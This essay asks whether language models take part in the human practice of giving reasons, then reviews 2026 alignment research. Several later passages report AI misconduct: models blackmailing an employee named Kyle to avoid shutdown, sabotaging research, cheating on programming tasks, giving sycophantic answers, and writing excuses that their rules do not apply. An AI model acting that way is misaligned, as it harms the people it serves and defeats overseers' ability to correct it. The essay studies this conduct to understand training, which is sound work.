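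We can also test whether a model responds only to which words go together by taking a riddle that appears on thousands of web pages and changing one detail so that the famous answer is wrong. A model that follows the familiar wording will still give the famous answer, while one that follows the inference will give the new one. A model might pass with some riddles and fail with others, which would suggest that its grasp of inference is patchy rather than absent. Sambrotta would not accept a pass as evidence of understanding, because Sambrotta thinks behaviour alone can't show that anyone understands. But that makes the complaint about a status the model lacks, rather than about which patterns it has learned.

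The philosopher Ryan Simonelli starts from a similar theory of meaning and is more hopeful. Simonelli's article *Sapience without sentience* (2026) takes its title from Brandom's terms for conceptual understanding (sapience) and the awareness we share with other animals (sentience). Simonelli is among those who think sapience might not require sentience, though philosophers commonly assume it does. Anyone who accepts Brandom's account of concepts has a reason to take this seriously. If grasping "red" means being able to tell that scarlet things are red and that red things aren't green, then a woman blind from birth can grasp it without knowing how red looks. But she has other experiences, so her case doesn't show that a creature with no experience at all could understand anything.

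Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also draws on Brandom, and argues that being able to play Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons is enough to bring an AI system into the space of reasons, however complex its network is. Sambrotta, replying to the general idea of sapience without sentience, argues that models lack more than feeling, because they can't be committed or entitled to anything. So Brandom's followers mostly agree about what the game is, but disagree about whether making the right moves and responding properly to other people's moves is enough to be playing it.

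### "Says who?"

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, describes what more might be involved. Suppose you look past a friend's shoulder and say "There is a tiger." A program that had learned to caption pictures might produce the same words for the same scene, which Schlangen calls norm conformance. Norm participation means treating the norm as a reason for what you said, one that people can ask for, offer and challenge. The animal may turn out to be a large tabby cat, or your friend may say that it is a leopard, since tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. You can refuse to accept her authority and ask "Says who?"

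Such disputes occasionally reach a court. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although a biologist would call them fruit. Most disputes are more ordinary. Schlangen cites a finding that about half of what children try to say between the ages of one and one and a half leads to repair, which means sorting out a failure to understand. An adult recognises what the child is trying to say and shows her how to say it.

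When Schlangen wrote in 2022, models could do little of this. Schlangen held two objects up to a computer screen and asked GPT-3 which was green, and it repeated an earlier remark about green being refreshing. The test was unfair because, as Schlangen says, GPT-3 had no camera. Models can now identify an animal in a photograph as a tiger and, if told it is a leopard, either accept the correction because of the spots or defend their answer by pointing to the stripes. Schlangen says that the ability to appeal to standards when challenged is a sign of participation, and by that measure models have improved considerably.

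Another of Schlangen's reasons, which has not dated in the same way, is that a system can't "suffer the consequences" of what it says, so the organisation that deploys it has to take on its commitments.

### Having something to lose

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) turns this into a general theory, on which a person and a model do communicate, but the person does all the normative work. Only people decide whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it counts for something only if people take it up. Fenoglio says that this would be true however capable the model was, that more fluent models only make it easier to forget, and that a model has no stake in the conversation.

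A speaker may not need a stake in getting things right. A bored pupil who doesn't care about his test has still made a mistake if he writes that 7 and 5 make 13. But people keep a practice going partly by making one another care about mistakes, and that would be hard to do with a participant who cared about nothing.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a way to look for stakes without first deciding whether models have feelings. On their account, an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. Models have no bodies to keep alive, but they can act as though something matters, either because they are told so in the prompt or because of their training. Anagnou and Salge call a stake that comes from training an emulated stake. They describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in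 a simulated meeting, on questions with no correct answer, after hearing their peers argue for the other option. Models went along with their peers more often when the ballot was named rather than secret, and when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models showed this social conformity.

Unlike a person who worries about her performance review, the model has no job to lose. Philosophers can disagree about whether acting as though one had something to lose is enough, but Anagnou and Salge also suggest a check that should interest both sides. A model, like some people, may apologise and promise to do better without changing what it does. If harsher penalties improve only the apology, they aren't threatening anything the model has at stake.

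### Answering for what one said

Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, think that to assert something, a speaker must produce words whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. They say a model that has had only pretraining fails the first requirement. We can see why, since such a model continues a false text as readily as a true one. The second requirement is close to what Schlangen and Fenoglio mean by accountability.

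Children can be accountable for what they say even though they don't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a four-year-old tells a visitor that the last train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. Her parents apologise, and nobody expects her to pay for the visitor's taxi. But what she said was false, her mother can tell her so, and next week she may remember that she was wrong.

Leighton thinks that models can't do this last part. Leighton calls a system norm-sensitive if it adjusts what it says to fit the norms, and norm-responsible if it also recognises that the norms bind it and takes responsibility for what it has said. Models are norm-sensitive. If a user asks what Paris is known for, then explains she meant Paris, Texas, a model will drop the Louvre and mention the replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. But a model may conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in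 the next that it is wrong, with no pressure to reconcile the two. Leighton doesn't think storing old conversations would help, because a system can retrieve a sentence without treating it as something it must defend or withdraw. Having the model write out its reasoning before it answers doesn't help either, since this only gives it more text to continue.

Forgetting doesn't by itself prevent anyone from making a claim. A man whose brain injury stops him from forming new memories might say that the chemist shuts at six, then take it back when his neighbour tells him that it now shuts at five. He has made a claim and withdrawn it, though he will have forgotten both by the evening. But nobody should rely on his promise to come to lunch on Friday unless someone writes it down. He participates fully in some parts of the practice and hardly at all in others.

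A model without lasting memory is in a similar position. It may also be talking to thousands of people at once, and it isn't clear that what it tells one of them should bind it when it talks to another. We know whom to ask when a person contradicts himself, but what a model says might bind it only within that conversation, bind it in every conversation, or bind the company that runs it.

Leighton says that models lack responsibility for conceptual reasons, so better training won't supply it. Yet much of the support for this comes from what models do, such as contradicting themselves across conversations. Developers could build a system that compares its new answers with its old ones and tells users when they differ. Leighton could reply that such a system still wouldn't *own* its answers. But if no behaviour could show that a system owns its answers, then the contradictions aren't evidence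 that current models don't own theirs.

Fenoglio avoids this problem by making participation depend on position from the start. On this view, being committed to something means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and penalise you. No test of ability can show that a system holds such a position, just as knowing the law doesn't make someone a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system this position.

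The comparison with a judge suits some of what we do with words, such as signing contracts, but it suits ordinary reasoning less well. Fenoglio holds that an output no human reads has no standing at all. Suppose one model writes a program overnight, another points out that the program will charge some customers twice, and the first fixes it. The morning shift may look at the program, which would provide some human uptake, but the objection was already a good one before anybody arrived, and it would have been just as good if someone had deleted the record.

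### The lion and the rumour

Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Fenoglio thinks this applies even more strongly to language models, because they don't share the practical background of human life. But a model differs from us in the opposite way to a lion, which gets hungry, sleeps and has young but has no words for any of it. The model has never been hungry, but it has all our words for these things, and people easily understand what it writes about trains, for example.

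The missing background matters more for some words than for others. If a model writes "I know just how you feel" to a widow, the sentence is false, or perhaps empty. But when it writes that 1002 comes after 1000, it is hard to see what difference having felt hunger would make. Fenoglio's argument therefore seems much stronger for grief than for arithmetic, although Wittgenstein thought that arithmetic, too, depends on people reacting in the same way.

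Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher in Newcastle, has a more generous view, summarised in a blog post called *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. He points out that people can talk meaningfully about black holes and bowel cancer without first-hand experience of either, because they trust communities of experts. Models might pick up content from human writing in a similar way. He accepts that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, and compares their output to rumours. Nobody in particular vouches for a rumour, but people can still interpret it, question it and trace its source. Wolfendale thinks the difference between us and the models is that others can ask us for reasons and change our views.

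Rumours do show that words can mean something without a speaker who means them. But every day people ask models what they meant, or point out a contradiction and get a better answer, and nobody can do either with a rumour. If models still aren't quite taking part in the practice, it must be because the changes that follow are too local or too brief to count as a change of view.

### Lessons and conversations

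Some people think that human feedback makes a model's training more like a child's, because it adds other people's reactions to what would otherwise be solitary prediction. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues make this comparison cautiously. Anagnou and Salge agree that fine-tuning with human feedback socially maintains a pattern of behaviour, since people reward the answers they prefer. But a dog that learns to sit for a biscuit already wanted the biscuit, whereas a model's only stake in training is the reward its developers design. Once the model is in use, the reward is gone, but the model still habitually acts as though pleasing the user mattered.

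Children also differ from a typical language model in being taught by the people they talk to. When a father says "No, that's a leopard", he is answering his daughter and teaching her at the same time. The people whose scores are used to train a typical model aren't talking to it. When people correct it in conversation, its weights stay the same unless the developers later train it on those conversations. So a model can have had more instruction and more conversation than any child, but have received hardly any of that instruction from the people it was talking to.

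If initiation is a process, this seems to me the best reason to deny that today's developers initiate their models into a practice. But it depends on current training methods, which developers could change. It also doesn't show that the finished model isn't a participant.

### Is a model like a beginner?

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with bots* (2024), place models partway into the practice. Sambrotta reports that they credit models with "proto-assertion", which resembles what children do when they start learning to talk. Sambrotta objects that a beginner has an incomplete grasp of the norms of inference, while a model responds to statistical norms instead. This objection repeats the claim that models respond to the wrong kind of norm, so it is open to the same doubts.

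The comparison with a toddler is also weak because a model isn't at an earlier stage of the same development. It is ahead of her in some ways and behind her in others. A toddler who says "milk" can't tell anyone what follows from its being milk, but she wants it, objects if she gets juice, and will be there tomorrow. A model can explain pasteurisation but doesn't want milk. The toddler also needs less help as people go on treating her as a speaker. A released model doesn't usually improve from being treated this way, so the courtesy that Meredith Williams described has much less effect on it.

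Sambrotta prefers to say that models simulate assertion and that their users engage in a kind of make-believe. The outputs are "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything. Make-believe can be informative, as when someone tells you that Brindisi is on the heel of Italy's boot. But a man who asks a chatbot which platform his train leaves from isn't pretending to have received an answer. He goes to the platform, and if the train isn't there, he concludes that the answer was wrong.

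Leighton concludes more broadly that people in such disputes mostly agree about what models do, but disagree because they have different theories of meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice explained meaning by a speaker's intention to produce a belief in a hearer through the hearer's recognition of that intention. His followers will say that models mean nothing because they have no such intentions. Followers of Brandom will look at how people take up, question and correct a model's output. Leighton recommends starting from these uses and adding further requirements only when they help to explain something. This is sensible advice, but Leighton doesn't quite follow it, because the requirement that a responsible speaker be self-aware is also an addition, which someone with a different theory might reject.

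### Do models have norms of their own?

A group of models might have norms of its own without having joined a human practice. Anagnou and Salge call a pattern of behaviour a norm if the members of a group converge on it and sustain it by rewarding or punishing one another, and if a similar group might have settled on something else. Researchers can test each of these conditions. For example, they can remove the members' means of affecting one another and see whether the pattern disappears.

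In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, 24 agents repeatedly met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five meetings, but the population came to use one name, and different populations settled on different names. Anagnou and Salge count this as a norm, although the experimenters supplied the points that gave the agents a reason to agree. Flint and colleagues then studied larger populations, partly by simulation. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement from the same starting conditions agreed on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The shared word in populations above that size is no longer a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition.

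This is a strange result if a norm is what makes some responses mistakes. An agent in the large population loses 50 points for a mismatch, just as it would in a small one, and the agents treat the mismatch no differently. We can use the definition to tell whether the outcome could have been different, which helps predict what groups of AI agents will do, but not whether any agent takes the other name to be *wrong* or only a way to lose points.

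### The marks of mastery

Another approach is to ask whether a model can do what we expect of someone who has mastered a practice.

Someone initiated into a practice can go on in new cases. Models clearly do this with "add 2", and they write sentences that nobody has written before. Wittgenstein thought that no fixed number of correct steps proves mastery, but that applies to pupils as well. Testing a model takes extra care, because it has trained on so much text that a problem that looks new to the examiner may have appeared in that text.

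She can also correct herself and give reasons. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined both abilities together. Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its answer as a set of commitments. Muhammad then pushed the discussion towards more morally loaded words, and later asked the model to suppose that a research finding conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't cleanly withdraw what it had said. This is one answer from one model, so it can't tell us much about models in general. It is still a good kind of test, because it is easy to give reasons for a view without being willing to give up the view when those reasons fail.

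A reason given after an answer can be a good one, even if it played no part in producing the answer. Wittgenstein's pupil who painted a red patch automatically could still justify it afterwards by comparing it with the sample. A critic may object that a model's reasons are also produced afterwards, but they could justify its answer in the same way. This depends on whether the model would change an answer that failed the check, as a pupil would repaint a patch that didn't match the sample.

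Someone who has mastered a practice can sometimes correct her teacher. A pupil who knows the right answer but abandons it when the teacher frowns has mastered the sum better than the practice of giving reasons. The evidence on whether models keep to right answers under social pressure is mixed. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues used questions that models answered correctly on their own. When the prompt showed several other participants all giving the same wrong answer, the models often gave it too, as many people did in the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect, sharply in two families of models and only slightly in two others, which had conformed little to begin with. Training on human approval can have the opposite effect, since it is one cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users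 what they want to hear.

### A proof and its author

The most impressive thing a participant can do is extend the practice. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

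The model could not have seen the answer in its training data, because no answer existed yet. It would have gone on correctly beyond the point any teacher had reached. The case also counts against one reading of Fenoglio's claim that only people enforce correctness. People designed Lean and chose the definitions, and without mathematicians there would be no such thing as a proof of the conjecture. But the proof would already be correct before anyone checked it, and people would discover this by checking.

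A sceptic can fairly reply that producing a correct proof doesn't make something a participant in mathematics. The proof checker Lean verifies every step, and nobody thinks it is a mathematician. Finding a proof, unlike checking one, requires choosing what to try and when to give up on it, and people normally learn to make those choices by being initiated into mathematics. But a mathematician also decides which questions are worth asking, defends her definitions to colleagues and answers their queries about details of her proofs.

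The mathematician's colleagues could agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether she should name it as an author of the paper, because an author both gets credit for finding the result and undertakes to answer for it. The model's part in the discovery would be a good argument for giving it credit. But if a reader found a mistake ten years after publication, the editor would write to a person or a company rather than to the model.

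### Facts about models and ideas about initiation

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That is true of many of these disputes, but not all. A simple way to tell whether it is true of a particular dispute is to ask what research finding would change somebody's mind.

Researchers can test whether a model follows an inference when familiar wording suggests a different answer, and whether it keeps to a right answer when everyone around it gives a wrong one. They can also test whether penalties change what it does or only make it apologize, and whether a correction still has an effect the next day. The results vary between models and will keep changing. The claim that models could never do these things is a prediction, and Schlangen's example of GPT-3 shows how quickly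 claims about what models can't do go out of date.

No experiment will settle whether a participant must have something of its own to lose, or must itself bear the consequences of what it says. Fenoglio and Simonelli could agree about everything a model did and still disagree on these questions. To make progress, we have to look at cases we already understand, such as the four-year-old who was wrong about the train and the man who can't remember what he said. These cases suggest that a speaker can make claims, and get them wrong, long before anyone could make the speaker bear the consequences, and that making promises takes more. If so, there may be no single answer to whether a model has entered the practice. Within one conversation about arithmetic, a model does most of what a participant does, but it can't yet be the one who answers the letter about page 40.

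## What happens when models are taught reasons as well as responses?

A boy whose mother scolds him for taking sweets from a shop may learn to leave that shop alone. If she also explains that the shopkeeper had to pay for the sweets, he may leave a market stall alone too. Knowing the reason for a lesson can help a learner apply it to cases nobody mentioned, and in 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether this is also true of language models.

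A learner can also extend a lesson to new cases without grasping the reason for it. A dog that has learned to salivate at one tone will salivate at similar tones. Conditioning spreads to whatever resembles the original cases, but someone who acts for a reason should also stop when the reason no longer applies, like the girl who wouldn't share her peanut butter sandwich with a boy whom peanuts made ill. This contrast is less clear with language models, because they can pick up quite abstract resemblances, such as that two situations both involve a broken promise. Subtle enough conditioning might therefore extend to much the same cases as a reason would.

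### Explaining what is wrong with blackmail

Anthropic's researchers had found that models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Other scenarios give the model an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of the tests on average.

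Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried to correct this with examples. They generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%. The researchers then produced new transcripts by adding text to the prompt, such as instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, which they removed before training. With the best set of transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%.

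Transcripts in both sets showed the model reasoning before it acted, but the more successful set included more about what was wrong with the option it rejected. In one transcript from the less successful set, the model sets out its task, a rival system's safety failures and a suggestion from staff that it sabotage the rival, and discusses what these mean for its goals. In one from the more successful set, the model writes that altering performance data would be falsifying records, and that it should object openly through the proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean this visible explanation, since they had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.

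In the most efficient training set, users ask for advice about their own dilemmas and the model gives a thoughtful answer. Although these conversations did not resemble the tests at all, three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

Perhaps the advice taught the model that coercion and betrayal are wrong, and the model applied this to its own case. A girl who often settles her brothers' quarrels may likewise begin to see her own differently. But the training may only have made a certain kind of writing more likely. People who write calmly about privacy and honesty rarely end with a threat, so a model that starts writing this way probably won't either.

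The advice differed from the other training data in more than its reasons. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19%. Rewriting can make an answer clearer, kinder and more cautious, and can change what it recommends. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same recommendations in equally good prose, but give the first model the right reasons and the second model reasons taken from other answers. If both models improved equally, the reasons would have helped only through their tone.

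Even if the right reasons did work better, we would still want to know whether the model could tell when they no longer applied. Suppose Kyle himself asks the model to help him write to his wife to confess the affair. A model that has merely learned to avoid private matters might refuse. But if it left the affair out of its earlier emails because using it would have been coercion, it has no reason to refuse now.

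Rewards can also have broad effects, so how widely good conduct spreads can't settle the question. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the areas covered in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

### The same examples with different reasons

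Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, kept the training examples the same and changed the reasons given for them. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. They trained two copies of a small model on different documents about its supposed taste in cheese. The model prefers the same cheeses in both sets of documents, but in one set it does so because it values things that ordinary people can afford, and in the other because it values things associated with America. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations, in which the model says, for example, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie.

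The copy trained on text about affordability later favored cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on text about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese conversations fit either value, and they also fit a mere taste in cheese. The examples given to the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 likewise fit more than one rule. The documents determined how each model extended its examples to new cases. This doesn't refute Wittgenstein's point that a learner can take an explanation in an odd way too. A model could have taken "affordable" to mean affordable until the year 2000 and expensive after that. It used the word more or less as we do because it had already read a vast amount of ordinary English.

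Models that had both read the documents and had the conversations about cheese generalised better than models that had only read the documents. The conversations about cheese therefore strengthened preferences about paintings, and which preferences they strengthened depended on what the model had read. Acting out a description, such as choosing a cheap painting after reading that a model values affordable things, doesn't fully explain this result. The reason given in the documents seems to have changed what the models learned from the conversations.

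A follower of Pavlov might still call this a chain of associations. The documents connected the cheeses with affordability, so strengthening one strengthened the other, much as the black square came to affect the dog through the metronome. We could test this by telling the model that a shortage has made cream cheese more expensive than Brie. The model should now prefer Brie if affordability is its reason, but keep preferring cream cheese if it has only associated the name "cream cheese" with approval.

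In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another included explanations of the values behind them, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Both additions reduced misconduct. Both also reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. In one model, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In another, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

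We would expect these results if the explanations helped the models interpret their rules. Suppose a boy who may not eat in his bedroom argues that crisps aren't food. If his parents add a rule about crisps, he can make the same argument about peanuts. If they explain that crumbs attract mice, he can work out for himself that peanuts are a bad idea and a glass of water is fine. But the explanations may also have made certain excuses less probable simply by condemning them. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing the models on an excuse that the documents never discuss and on a real exception that the reason allows. A model that rejected both would have learned to reject exceptions in general.

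### When the examples contradict the lesson

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such lessons can be fragile. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. Others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the crew with priority under the charter was also the cheapest. When these were later different crews, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and a model that had read about choosing the cheapest crew did so 92% of the time.

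The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with assignments that breached the charter by giving the work to the cheapest crew. After this training, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. The model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before when asked about it.

The change has a simpler explanation than that the model never cared about the charter. Choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 new examples, while following the charter fits only 8,028. A pupil who looks for the rule behind his lessons should prefer the one that fits them all. Children can learn in a similar way from parents who praise generosity but are stingy whenever it would require a sacrifice. They learn from the few cases that reveal this, and may go on praising generosity themselves.

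A participant in the practice could call those 164 assignments mistakes. Before training a model on them, researchers could ask it which assignments break the charter. If it picks out all 164 and explains why, but training on them still changes what it does, then its ability to recognise a breach did not protect its conduct. If instead it resisted the examples it had identified as breaches, while still learning from the others, it would be treating the charter as a standard for judging its lessons.

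Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. Without the contradictory examples, the charter model kept choosing the right crew as the extra cost rose. Baum and colleagues argued that learning from reward gives a model norms only as prices, but the charter model had learned from documents and examples, and within the range tested it did not trade the charter off against money. After the contradictory examples, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose.

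Documents were also a weak substitute for examples. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, adding documents about the whole charter raised one model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them. McDowell's account of upbringing might lead us to expect this, since Aristotle's pupil learns *that* certain actions are good by doing them and only gradually learns *why*.

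OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an earlier experiment that used stories in which AI systems acted well or badly, with explanations of why they avoided the alternative. Researchers gave one model the good stories and another the bad ones, then trained both on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The two models differed on questions close to the stories but scored much the same in more realistic tests. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the model given the bad stories did better. Perhaps both kinds of story mainly made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent.

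### When reward favours misconduct

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether reasons help a model keep to its rules when later training rewards breaking them. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on constitutions that shared five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The first constitution gave no reasons for the rules. The second gave only the reason that the constitution assigned them. The third based the other four rules on loyalty to America. Under this constitution, for example, the model should refuse to help with harm because other countries won't adopt American AI if they think it is dangerous, and because Americans are among the most likely victims.

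When the researchers asked these models why they preferred a cheese or a company, the version with assigned rules usually cited its constitution and the version with national loyalty cited benefits to America. But training had rewarded these answers. A judge withheld the reward if a model answered "why?" with a reason different from the one in its constitution. Because the models had learned to give these reasons when asked, we can't tell from their answers whether the reasons affected their choices.

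The two constitutions also require different responses to new facts. Under the one based on loyalty, the model should rate a foreign cheese more highly if its production moves to Wisconsin, while under the one with assigned rules, the preference should stay the same whatever happens to the cheese. Researchers could tell both models that a French cheese is now made in Wisconsin and check whether either model's preference changes. If neither does, the different explanations have made no difference to what the models prefer.

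Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for helping with harmful requests that came in a particular disguise and, in a separate experiment, for cheating on programming tasks. The earlier training on a constitution, which they call character training, prevented neither kind of misconduct. Halfway through the training on harmful requests, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in the same disguise, compared with 82% for the original model under the same rewards. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned just as slowly, so that rule does not seem to have caused the delay.

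The three constitutions differed little in their effects. Before the contrary training, there was weak evidence that reasons helped. In tests like the one with Kyle, the model with assigned rules did harmful things in 9.6% of cases and the model with bare rules in 6.5%. The model with national loyalty did so in 3.7%, not clearly more than the original model's 2.4%. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the difference may have been due to chance. After the contrary training, no constitution did consistently better than the others.

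The models did differ in what they wrote before answering. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the private reasoning included an argument that the model's rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same contrary training. One character-trained model, given a request about fraud, wrote that nobody's life was in danger, so the rule against serious harm did not forbid it to help.

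Unlike a dog that steals food, a person who argues that a rule doesn't cover her case at least treats the rule as something she has to answer to. Perhaps the models did too, but their training could explain their excuses even if they didn't. During character training, the researchers trained the models on reasoning that referred explicitly to the relevant parts of the constitution. Later they rewarded harmful answers. We would expect a model with both habits to mention its rule and then find a way around it, whether or not it treated the rule as binding.

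Refuting the model's excuse could help decide between these explanations. If a model helps with fraud because it has concluded that fraud isn't serious harm, it should stop when the user points out that a victim may lose her savings. A model that accepts the point and immediately finds another excuse is not acting on either excuse. Khursheed and colleagues tried something related by giving the models the constitution again, or starting their reasoning with a reminder of it. This did not bring harmful answers back near their earlier level, which is some evidence for conditioning.

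It is harder to conclude that reasons don't matter, because the constitution based on loyalty gave a poor reason not to help with fraud. The most obvious reason is the harm to the victim, but the constitution mostly appealed to America's reputation and prosperity. Similarly, a child who learns not to hit her brother because the neighbours might hear has learned a poor reason. Li and colleagues explained their rules by the values behind them and found less policy misuse, but they did not then reward misconduct, so we don't know whether the effect of better reasons would have lasted longer under such rewards.

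### Do the stated reasons move the model?

In most of these experiments the model writes down a reason, and we want to know whether that reason affects what it does. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a method that tests explanations by changing the prompt. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in another model, then edits the prompt to see what makes the behaviour more or less frequent. For example, the model Gemma kept misunderstanding a short piece of code, and the agent suggested that the names "min" and "max" had misled it. If so, the mistake should become rarer with different names, which the agent can check by renaming them and running the model thirty times.

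We could test moral explanations in the same way. Suppose a model declines to mention Kyle's affair and says that mentioning it would be coercion. If the model behaves differently only when we change its name or remove the word "blackmail" from the prompt, its explanation was probably wrong. Anthropic's other experiments suggest that such details matter, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI wasn't named Claude.

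Looking inside a model does not yet make its behaviour easier to predict. Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. It did no better than an agent that had only the transcript. They also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, and these models improved even on kinds of cases they had not been trained on. Training models to explain their behaviour freely had weaker and more mixed results.

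A model can predict its own behaviour well without acting for reasons, just as a man can know that he is rude when he is hungry and do nothing about it. Using the knowledge matters more than having it. If he realises that he called a colleague's plan stupid because he had missed lunch, he can look at the plan again. Likewise, a model that predicts it would have read the code differently with other names should treat its reading as unreliable and check it. If it predicts the effect of the names correctly but keeps its mistaken answer, it isn't using that prediction as a reason to reconsider.

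*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model's explanations and behaviour to agree. The researchers asked a small model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. Separately, they gave it a request of that type. Other copies of the model scored whether the response fitted the description. The researchers could then reward better descriptions of what the model already did, or responses that fitted its descriptions.

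The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he takes. The man picks up margarine. If his own list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's list says butter, the mistake is in the list. Training the explanations makes the model better at describing actions, which is the detective's task. Training the behaviour makes it more like the shopper, who has to act as his list says.

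Both kinds of training worked. To test the model's explanations, Pres and colleagues had another model write new requests that the first model should refuse according to those explanations. The first model refused 36% of these requests before the researchers trained its explanations and 92% afterwards. When they trained its behaviour instead, the share of attacks that got it to give harmful help fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the share of ordinary harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 10%.

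Following a rule involves the shopper's kind of agreement, so training the behaviour comes closer to what we are looking for. Brandom would say that a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and here the model at least comes to do what it said it would. But the model can't see its description when it answers a request, and the reward only makes matching answers more probable. To test whether its conduct depends on the rule, we could persuade the model in conversation that one of its rules is too strict, then give it a request that only the old rule forbids. A person who had refused because of the rule would now help, but a model with a trained habit might still refuse, even after agreeing that the rule was too strict.

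A model's stated principle can also match its actions only because the principle is vague. Without safeguards, the model tended to say that its principle was to "be safe" in every situation, which is consistent with almost anything it might do. A model can also act consistently on a bad principle, like an employee who says he always agrees with the boss and does. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven other methods of making models agree with themselves, using models deliberately given various faults. The methods generally reduced cheating but strengthened sycophancy.

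### A test for the wayward pupil

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher returned to Kripke's version of the problem, in which any set of correct sums, however large, fits more than one rule. They argue that a model's correct answers, even to new questions, don't show that it has the right rule. So they tested whether models could form a general rule from a case, apply it to other cases, and apply a rule repeatedly to its own results.

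In one example, Janet gets 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The tester assigns the letters a, b, c and d to these numbers, and the model should find that she earns (a − b − c)d. It then has to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic pieces, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17, or $3,485.

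Two models solved the new problems directly about equally often, 91.6% and 90.2% of the time. But when they had to find and use a formula, the first succeeded 86.9% of the time and the second only 72.0%. With much larger numbers, these rates fell to 43.5% and 30.4%, although the formulas stayed the same.

In another test, the models had to add two numbers digit by digit, following a stated procedure and writing out each step. The best model got 90 out of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, but it got both the answer and every step right in only 24. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right.

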